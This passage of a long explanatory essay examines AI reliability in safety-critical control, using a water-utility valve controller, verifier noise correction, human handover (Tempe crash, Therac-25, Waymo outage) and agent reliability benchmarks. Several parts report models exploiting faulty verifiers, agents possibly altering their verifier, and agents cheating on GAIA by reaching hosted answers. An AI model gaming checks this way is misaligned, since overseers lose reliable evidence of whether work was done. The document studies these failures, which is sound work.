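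Suppose a verifier accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of correct ones, so J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. The forward correction then gives a pass a weight of 0.2 and a fail a weight of −0.8. Correct answers pass 80 per cent of the time, so their average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. For wrong answers, the average is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Training therefore pushes against wrong answers only, in proportion to J. The method requires only the rate at which the verifier rejects correct answers, and it avoids the erratic results that come from dividing by a small J.

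Cai and colleagues estimated how often a real rule-based checker rejected correct answers by having a small AI model re-examine some of the rejected answers during training. With this estimate, the forward correction improved average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points on four models. Using the small model as the judge gave worse results on all four than using the checker without correction.

The gain was much larger in a test with artificial noise, in which the verifier accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejected either 5 or 45 per cent of correct ones, depending on their format. Average accuracy fell from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent without correction, but rose to 31.9 per cent with the forward method. The fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sign of J alone determines the outcome, since J was at least 0.35 for every format. The fall may be partly because identical answers to a question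 always got the same verdict, so the errors did not average out as independent errors would.

According to Gupta and Joshi, no one has tested either correction against an exploitable error, and there is reason to expect poor results. The forward method would still give a reliable exploit a weight of 0.2 every time, and proper attempts that fail a weight of −0.8. The method also did not work on labels that followed the model's own mistakes, even when researchers gave it the true error rates.

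Better verifiers have helped less than their accuracy would suggest. In one study Gupta and Joshi cite, adding a small model to re-examine rejected answers gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6 per cent longer. Another verifier was far more accurate than the standard checker, but training with it gained only 0.8 points. Training an AI judge on its known weaknesses prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. However, a new search still found inputs that the improved judge wrongly accepted between 9 and 31 per cent of the time.

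Engineers can also repair the worst parts of a verifier before training. In the study of leaky test suites, sampling 16 answers per task was enough to predict where wrong programs would earn rewards. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of those rewards.

Occasional checks against the truth are the most direct remedy. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. One step in ten was enough to fix most of the plateaus, but preventing collapse took one step in two. The models usually kept producing the feature that had made the faulty verifier accept wrong answers, but alongside correct working. Since the faulty verifier then accepted everything, the models learned only from the steps with the perfect one. For a utility, a trusted check might mean digging up the pipe, and doing that for half of all training decisions would be very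 expensive.

### What would settle the question

The evidence comes from a narrow range of systems. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The models rarely have more than 32 billion parameters. None of the studies trains an agent (a system that takes many actions with tools) against an imperfect verifier of its actions. An agent may have more ways to fool its verifier, and in some settings it could alter the verifier.

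A useful experiment would train agents from several model families in a simulated water network, where the simulator records every burst main. One group would learn from verdicts with random errors and the other from verdicts with an exploitable error, and both sets of verdicts would start with the same J. Before training, the researchers would measure the frequency and conditional advantage of the exploitable behaviour and publish a prediction. They would then compare noise correction, a worst-case method and trusted checks at equal cost, with random rewards as a baseline, and continue training until accuracy stopped changing.

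If noise correction matched the other methods on the exploitable error, a utility could concentrate on measuring its error rates. If it did well only on the random errors, the utility would first have to find out which kind of error it had, which Moya and colleagues' proof shows would require some checks against the truth.

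## Whether handing over to a human works

Most checks against the truth need a person, such as an on-site inspector, and so do many of the safeguards in earlier sections. A controller that abstains passes the case to an operator, and a monitor that blocks an order usually calls one. These designs depend on the operator paying attention, judging the case better than the machine can, and having the time and authority to act. Supporters of human oversight think that good staffing and training can create these conditions, but critics argue that automation itself tends to undermine them.

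### What people add

Operators can use information that the controller lacks. They can phone the fire brigade to ask whether a crew has opened a hydrant, or remember that contractors are digging in the affected street. Handing over can reduce mistakes even if operators misjudge some cases. In the earlier example, the controller passed on 1,000 doubtful pressure drops, of which it would have misjudged 400. If operators misjudge 100 of them, total mistakes fall from 670 to 370.

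Evidence from real work comes from Sweden's MASAI breast screening trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, an AI system scored each mammogram first, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one radiologist read the rest. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists did 44 per cent less reading in the AI group. Follow-up results from 2026 also showed slightly fewer cancers coming to light between screenings in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), so radiologists do not seem to have missed more cancers by reading less.

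These radiologists worked in favourable conditions. They read mammograms routinely, which kept them in practice, and no image needed a decision within seconds.

### Bainbridge's ironies

An operator who takes over from a valve controller once or twice a year has neither advantage. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains the problem, mainly for industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators with the rest. Operators learn how a plant responds by running it by hand, and they lose that skill when they only watch. Yet they have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running.

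Operators who take over from an automated system also start with less information. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, which an operator answering an alarm has no time to do.

Operators also struggle to monitor an automatic system. According to the studies Bainbridge cites, after about half an hour even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert operators to a problem, but someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pump speeds up as a leak grows, the pressure looks normal until the pump reaches its limit, and the operator then faces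 a large leak with no warning.

Better automation gives operators less practice at handling emergencies. If ten operators share two real emergencies a year, each handles one every five years on average. If a better controller halves the number of emergencies, each operator handles one every ten years. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a 2012 review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that ironies such as this one remained.

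People may lose skill within months of starting to work with AI. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

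### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over. The timings below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

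| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
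| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its design did not account for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. When it finally detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless braking. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take control, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. The system was also designed not to brake hard if braking could soften a crash but not prevent it.

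Earlier in the trip, the same operator had taken control three seconds after an alert. The investigators' calculations imply that a driver had to start braking about two seconds before impact to stop in time. With another three-second response, the alert would have had to sound about five seconds before impact. At that point the system still placed the pedestrian outside the car's path, so any alert based on its own assessment would have come too late.

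The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond. But the operator's phone was streaming a television programme, and she had been looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras faced the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail, so a designer should expect attention to lapse after dozens of uneventful trips.

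### When confirming becomes a habit

A system can ask operators to confirm its actions, which at least requires them to do something, but a confirmation can mean little. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a treatment with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron beam and quickly corrected it. Because of a software fault that appeared only when someone edited quickly, the machine was set up wrongly and delivered a massive overdose.

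The machine then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals did not explain. It also reported that the patient had received only 6 units of radiation instead of 202. The operator pressed P for "proceed", as she usually did after a pause. The patient was already getting up to find help, but she could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180, and he died five months later.

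The machine allowed operators to press P up to five times before requiring a full reset. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

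Suppose a clinic has 40 such stops a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous (both figures are invented). Pressing P is then right 9,999 times out of 10,000, and a dangerous stop comes about once in 250 working days. A confirmation protects the patient only if the operator can recognise the dangerous one, and in Tyler the display indicated the opposite error.

People also found the fault. After a second patient received an overdose three weeks later, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service. He and the operator repeated her keystrokes until they could produce the malfunction at will, which the manufacturer's engineers had failed to do after the first accident. In Military Times in March 2026, the crisis engineer Mikey Dickerson used the Therac-25 to argue that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "a design failure". The Tyler accidents support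 that claim, but Hager had a much wider job, with the time to investigate and the authority to stop treatment.

### Experiments on people and AI together

Individual accidents cannot show how often oversight works. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measures differences in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 means that one group's average was half a standard deviation above the other's.

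On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In a test on bird photographs, for example, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In a test on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

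This is stronger evidence against having people approve every decision than against abstention. A controller that outperforms its operators overall may still do worse than them on the cases it declines, which are the only ones it hands over. The AI systems in these experiments are also old. More capable systems will outperform people on more tasks, and the meta-analysis suggests that human review of every decision will then do more harm.

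Handing over to a human can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, and the others scored 84.9 per cent. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable the people overseeing high-risk systems to stay aware of automation bias. The trial suggests that awareness alone will not prevent it, although the sample was small and the doctors were not treating real patients.

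Automation bias removes much of the benefit of a handover because operators who defer to the controller repeat its mistakes. Suppose operators judge half of the 1,000 doubtful drops themselves and get 10 per cent wrong, but accept the controller's best guess on the other half, where it is wrong 40 per cent of the time. They then misjudge 50 + 200 = 250 drops, instead of the 100 they would get wrong if they judged every drop themselves. The utility could hide the controller's guess until the operator has recorded an opinion, but this would slow each decision.

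### A thousand vehicles asking at once

Even attentive and skilled staff can help only so many systems at a time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 self-driving vehicles, and each needs two minutes of remote help every ten hours. On average, this occupies

1,000 × 2 / 600 ≈ 3.3 operators

If requests arrive at random times, a team of ten can answer more than 99 per cent of them without delay. But if something makes every vehicle send a request every ten minutes, the requests would occupy 200 operators.

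A team of ten would fall behind immediately, because it can answer five requests a minute and the vehicles would initially send 100. If each vehicle stops until it gets an answer, about 900 of the 1,000 would be standing still after half an hour. In the long run, vehicles would wait about three hours for each answer. This is a common-cause failure, because a single event makes all the vehicles need help and overloads the team they share as a backup.

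On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its robotaxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in confirmation requests caused delays that worsened the existing congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over. Waymo says the same procedure had worked in smaller outages.

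Waymo has not said how many staff were on duty or how long the cars waited, so outsiders cannot compare its case with the calculation above. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The safety researcher Missy Cummings, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), said it showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help. Some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS, an internet and society centre, points out that to clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they treat every car as a separate case.

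### Can better organisation fix it?

Some of these problems have practical remedies. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impossible, practice on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, so she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of set responses. Uber put a second operator back in each car after the crash and installed cameras that send an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

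Hiring for the peak is expensive if it means paying 200 people to do work that three or four could do on a normal day. A company can instead run fewer vehicles, or let one answer apply to many of them. During a power cut, for example, one supervisor could tell every car in a district to treat dark signals as four-way stops, without each car having to ask. Waymo's main technical change similarly gives its cars information about outages so that they act more decisively. Sharing information this way reduces the number of requests, but wrong information can mislead the whole fleet at once.

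A system can also protect people without waiting for an operator. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response at whatever cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. The Tempe car had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three.

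Stopping may be safe when one vehicle does it but not when many do. A robotaxi waiting at a dark junction is unlikely to hit anyone, but a hundred of them can hold up an ambulance. The fallback therefore has to include a place to stop that the cars can reach without help.

Dietterich argues in *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* that the whole organisation around an AI system has to be reliable. He draws on studies of air traffic control, nuclear plants and aircraft carriers by Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. These organisations assume that their systems can fail in ways nobody has seen yet, and investigate near misses as symptoms of a problem. They are slow to accept simple explanations, keep close track of current operations and practise improvising. In a crisis, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision,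 whatever their rank.

In undated slides, Dietterich graded autonomous systems and teams of people and AI on several of these abilities. Autonomous systems got an A for keeping track of a situation but an F for improvising solutions. The teams got a D for improvising and only a C for keeping track, because of poor interfaces and communication. The grades are one expert's judgement, but they show a risk of handing over, since the people who may find a solution often lack the information the machine has. Dietterich wants AI systems to monitor the human team as well, and to switch to a safe backup plan if teamwork breaks down. He concludes that nobody should deploy AI without ensuring that the human organisation is highly reliable.

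That condition is demanding, and the evidence for it is limited. The original researchers chose organisations that already had good safety records, so their work shows how such organisations behave but not whether a water utility that copied them would become as safe. Perrow would also object that some accidents are unavoidable in complex systems, however well people organise. But a utility that never investigates near misses has little reason to believe its operators will cope with a real emergency.

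### Measuring a takeover

A utility can test whether handover works by running drills and counting how often operators make the right decision and carry it out before the deadline. The drills should come unannounced during ordinary shifts, because people who expect an emergency pay more attention. They could replay recorded emergencies on a copy of the console. Bainbridge warned against making the real system fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it.

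The utility should run drills that give the same cases to the controller alone, to operators who can't see the controller's suggestion, and to operators who can. If the operators who see the suggestion do no better than the controller, the handover adds only delay. The utility should repeat the drills after a year or two of automation to detect any loss of skill, and run some with many alarms at once.

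Suppose a burst main floods an underpass within 20 minutes and the valve takes 5 minutes to close, which leaves 15 minutes to decide. In drills with a single alarm, operators decide correctly within 6 minutes 95 per cent of the time. If a storm sets off 12 alarms and the two operators on duty need 6 minutes for each, they will decide only four in time, and the last two will wait 36 minutes. This utility can rely on its operators for most isolated bursts, but for storms it needs to choose in advance what the controller will do at each main if no operator decides in time.

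## Whether more capable models are more reliable

If the valve controller made fewer mistakes, it would need its two operators less often on a stormy night. The easiest way to reduce its mistakes may be to wait for a better model.

The case for waiting for more capable models is that models have been failing less. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that the length of task they could complete was doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Stronger models also break fewer rules. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which scores 15 AI agents, the least accurate agent broke a rule in 33 per cent of its tasks and the most accurate in 1 per cent. Most of the agents also kept working when their tools returned errors. If general progress improves all of this, a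 utility has little reason to pay for separate remedies that the next model may make unnecessary.

METR holds a cautious version of this view. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that progress looks very similar whether the required success rate is 50 or 80 per cent, and METR expects a similar trend at higher rates. The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, makes a bolder projection in its scenario *AI 2027*, which extends a trend of this kind until AI systems surpass human researchers.

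### The Princeton study

The tracker's scores come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves searching the web, reading files and combining the results. They also attempted 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles an airline's customer service and can change bookings or issue refunds. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but the study left out 24 in which an earlier check had found errors.

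Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, with typos and abbreviations, made some tool calls fail, and changed the format of dates and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o searched the records for broken rules.

The study divides reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts.
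- Robustness, in this study, is accuracy under faults, format changes or rewording, as a share of normal accuracy.
- Predictability is whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate (calibration), and whether it is more confident about tasks it gets right than about tasks it gets wrong (discrimination).
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that could do.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1 per cent.

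### Measuring consistency

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

This gives 0 for a success rate of 50 per cent, 0.36 for 80 per cent and 1 for 100 per cent. An agent that always fails also scores 1. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows that this small model from 2024 completed 20.5 per cent of τ-bench tasks but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency, mostly because it failed the same tasks every time.

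A consistent failure can be easier to manage than an erratic one. Suppose two controllers each judge 60 per cent of pressure drops correctly. The first is always right about the same 60 per cent and always wrong about the rest, so it scores 1 for consistency. Its engineers can find out which drops it misjudges and send those to an operator. The second has a 60 per cent chance of being right about any drop, so it scores 0.04, and its engineers cannot tell in advance which drops it will misjudge.

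Inconsistency also explains why an agent can do well in demonstrations and badly in service. An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has a 99.97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, but only a 33 per cent chance of succeeding in all five.

A draft of the study scored any task with both successes and failures as 0, even if the agent succeeded in four runs out of five. The revised formula corrects this, but with five runs per task it still overstates how steady erratic agents are. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of success on every task should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2 because some sets of five runs will be lopsided by chance.

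### What improved

Accuracy rose steadily over two years of model releases, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated, especially Anthropic's, and broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. Consistency changed little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

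Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The tracker measures discrimination as the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so random confidence ratings would score about 0.5. The most accurate agent completed 80 per cent of its tasks but scored only 0.54 on discrimination. A valve controller with these scores would be right most of the time, but its confidence ratings would be little help in deciding which cases to pass to an operator.

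Agents coped better with broken tools than with reworded instructions, which caused large drops in accuracy for several models on GAIA. However, the fault test was fairly mild. The test program made 20 per cent of tool calls fail, but according to its published pseudocode, it then retried each failed call up to three times, so only about 2 per cent of calls would return an error to the agent.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the two benchmarks they used cover a narrow range of real work, and that they ran each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Other scaffolds could give different results. They also relied on an AI judge for safety, and their choice of metrics was partly subjective. Where possible, they turned off random sampling of the models' words, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The study did not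 cover deliberate attacks.

Some agents had cheated by going straight to websites that hosted the GAIA answers, and a file the agents could access also contained the answers. The revised study removed both ways of cheating.

### Does enough accuracy make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent, and could be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. But they say that current agents are far from perfect, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. Until agents are nearly perfect, two can be equally accurate while one fails on a known set of tasks and the other fails unpredictably.

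The accuracy an agent needs depends on the stakes. In *New Paper*, a post about the earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that autonomous high-stakes work requires between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent accuracy, and doubted that agents based on language models were on track to reach it. They acknowledged that agents would reach 100 per cent in three years if the modest improvement in their reliability score continued in a straight line. They considered this unrealistic because they expected going from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. If each tenfold reduction in errors took two years, an agent at 90 per cent would need eight years to reach 99.999.

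The tracker's figures offer some support for the view that more capable models are more reliable. The four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for overall reliability and for outcome consistency. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92.

Part of this correlation comes from how the predictability score is calculated. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If an agent always reports 100 per cent confidence, its score equals its accuracy. Its score therefore rises as it succeeds more often, even if it never learns to recognise its failures.

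Reliability also improves more slowly than accuracy when each is measured by its distance from a perfect score. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the failure rate falls from 83 to 20 per cent, a factor of about four, while the gap between the overall reliability score and a perfect 1 falls from 0.31 to 0.15, a factor of about two. More accurate agents tend to be more reliable, but accuracy is an incomplete guide to reliability, and a particularly poor guide to whether an agent can recognise its own mistakes.

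### Succeeding half the time and most of the time

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, and its 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way.

Models can rank differently on their 50 per cent and 80 per cent time horizons, which are the lengths of task they can complete at those success rates. In late 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizons at 2 hours 42 minutes for 50 per cent success and 32 minutes for 80 per cent. It then estimated Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. Opus could do much longer tasks with 50 per cent success, but not with 80 per cent.

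The comparison is uncertain. The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the 50 per cent horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A commenter suggests that failures on tasks of less than a minute pulled down the 80 per cent horizon. The commenter also notes that Opus solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours, but about half of those lasting four to sixteen hours. A curve on which success always falls as tasks get longer cannot fit that pattern well. METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and corrected its method, so its current estimates differ.

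The gap between the horizons shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent had the same chance of going wrong in every minute of work, its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. For Opus, it was less than a tenth, which suggests that it failed some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. METR found a similar pattern in GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

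A utility would care more about a 99 per cent horizon. Extending the late-2025 curves that far gives about 45 seconds for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 7 seconds for Opus. These figures are only rough illustrations. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

If METR is right that all the horizons grow at the same pace, models will become very reliable on short tasks fairly soon. Doubling every four months would take a 99 per cent horizon from 45 seconds to an hour in a little over two years. On GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's curve, each doubling divides the odds of failure on a task of fixed length by about 1.8, so a tenfold reduction would take about 16 months at that pace. The Princeton group similarly expects each tenfold reduction to be about as hard as the last. The two groups disagree mainly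 about how long each reduction takes and whether the curve keeps its shape, which it did not between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5.

### A hundred steps in a row

Longer tasks usually have more steps, and each is another chance to fail. Suppose an agent manages the water network through a storm in 100 steps, such as reading gauges, sending crews and closing valves. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is

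0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37 per cent. To get through 99 per cent of storms without an error, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.99 per cent per step.

Recovering from errors greatly improves the agent's chance of getting through the storm. The chance rises to 61 per cent if the agent notices and repairs half of its errors before they do harm, and to 90 per cent if it repairs nine in ten. But an agent can repair only the errors it notices, so poor discrimination does more harm in long tasks. Some errors cannot be undone, such as slamming a valve shut and bursting the pipe. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability to the Princeton dimensions for agents that act on the outside world, and recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task instead of only the final result.

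The 37 per cent figure also depends on errors being independent. Suppose half of all storms cause no errors, and in the other half each step fails 2 per cent of the time. The average error rate is still 1 per cent per step, but the agent gets through 57 per cent of storms. When errors cluster, fewer storms have any errors, but those that do have more of them.

Clustering also limits how much a retry helps. If an agent has an independent 50 per cent chance of success on each attempt, and a dependable check shows whether it succeeded, a second attempt raises its overall chance to 75 per cent, but retrying doesn't help with a task the agent always fails. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* claims that agents' failures on routine business tasks mostly recur on a retry, persist after upgrades and also affect rival companies' models. Toloka sells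 data and testing services to AI developers, so its claim needs independent confirmation, but it fits the finding that GPT-5 always failed a third of tasks.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, argues that higher benchmark scores do not show that developers have solved these problems. It also finds credible improvements in some areas and warns against dismissing progress because failures remain.

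### Training agents with faulty tools

Developers can also train agents to expect errors. Most agents learn in simulations where users are clear and tools work. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai et al., 2026) made some simulated users vague, inconsistent or long-winded, and made some tool replies fail, break off, mislead or include irrelevant details. It kept the underlying goal the same so that the rewards would remain valid.

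Training starts without noise. When the agent's success rate with noise comes within 5 percentage points of its rate without noise, the method makes noise more frequent and more severe, up to a maximum of half of all attempts. When calculating advantages, it compares noisy attempts only with other noisy ones, because otherwise it could penalise a good attempt for a tool's failure.

Chen and colleagues tested two models on noisy tasks in six areas, including airline bookings and food delivery. The table shows the average share of attempts that succeeded.

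| Model | Before training | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.5% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

After training with noise, the smaller model did better than the untrained larger one, which has four times as many parameters. But about two thirds of its improvement came from ordinary training, and the best agent still failed two thirds of its attempts. Chen and colleagues report that results on tests without noise also improved.

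The training did not make the agents consistent. On airline tasks, the larger model succeeded in 46 per cent of attempts and solved 70 per cent of the tasks at least once in four tries, so it solved many tasks on some tries but not others. A utility could train its controller in the same way, using simulated gauges that freeze or drift. This would prepare the controller for the kinds of fault its engineers simulated, but it is uncertain how much it would help with other kinds.

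### Models released since the study

In late November 2026, the Princeton tracker still had no scores for models released after May. Its newest results supported the original conclusion, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

*OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts. This figure is more informative than a best-of-five score, but it does not separate consistency from accuracy. An agent with a 91 per cent chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt would score about the same, as would one that always answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly and always failed the rest.

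*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The figures come from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update also included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

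Results from everyday work are also less impressive. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23 per cent in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real-work tasks OpenAI's agents could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

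*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including two that lead its index of general capabilities.

Deciding whether to close one valve is a narrow task, and a crew can eventually check the answer, so it is closer to METR's usual tasks than to open-ended research. Managing a whole network through a storm is more like the messy work on which agents have done worse.

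### A trend that would settle it

Researchers could test each new generation of models on the same tasks, with the same faults and rewording, and track the failure rate at each task length. If METR's expectation is right, the 80, 95 and 99 per cent horizons will grow as fast as the 50 per cent horizon. If they grow more slowly, more capable models will keep taking on longer jobs without becoming dependable at short ones.

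For a utility, the failure rate on its own decisions matters most. If a controller misjudges one pressure drop in 100 and that rate falls tenfold every 16 months, it will reach one in 10,000 in less than three years, though confirming a rate that low would take very many trials. If the rate levels off at one in 200, waiting for better models will not be enough.

Comparing old and new models that are equally accurate on the same tasks would help explain the trend. If the newer models are more consistent and better at recognising their failures, reliability is improving separately from accuracy. If not, any gains in reliability probably come from higher accuracy alone, and newer agents will be no better at warning their operators about the mistakes they still make.

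## Whether testing can show enough reliability

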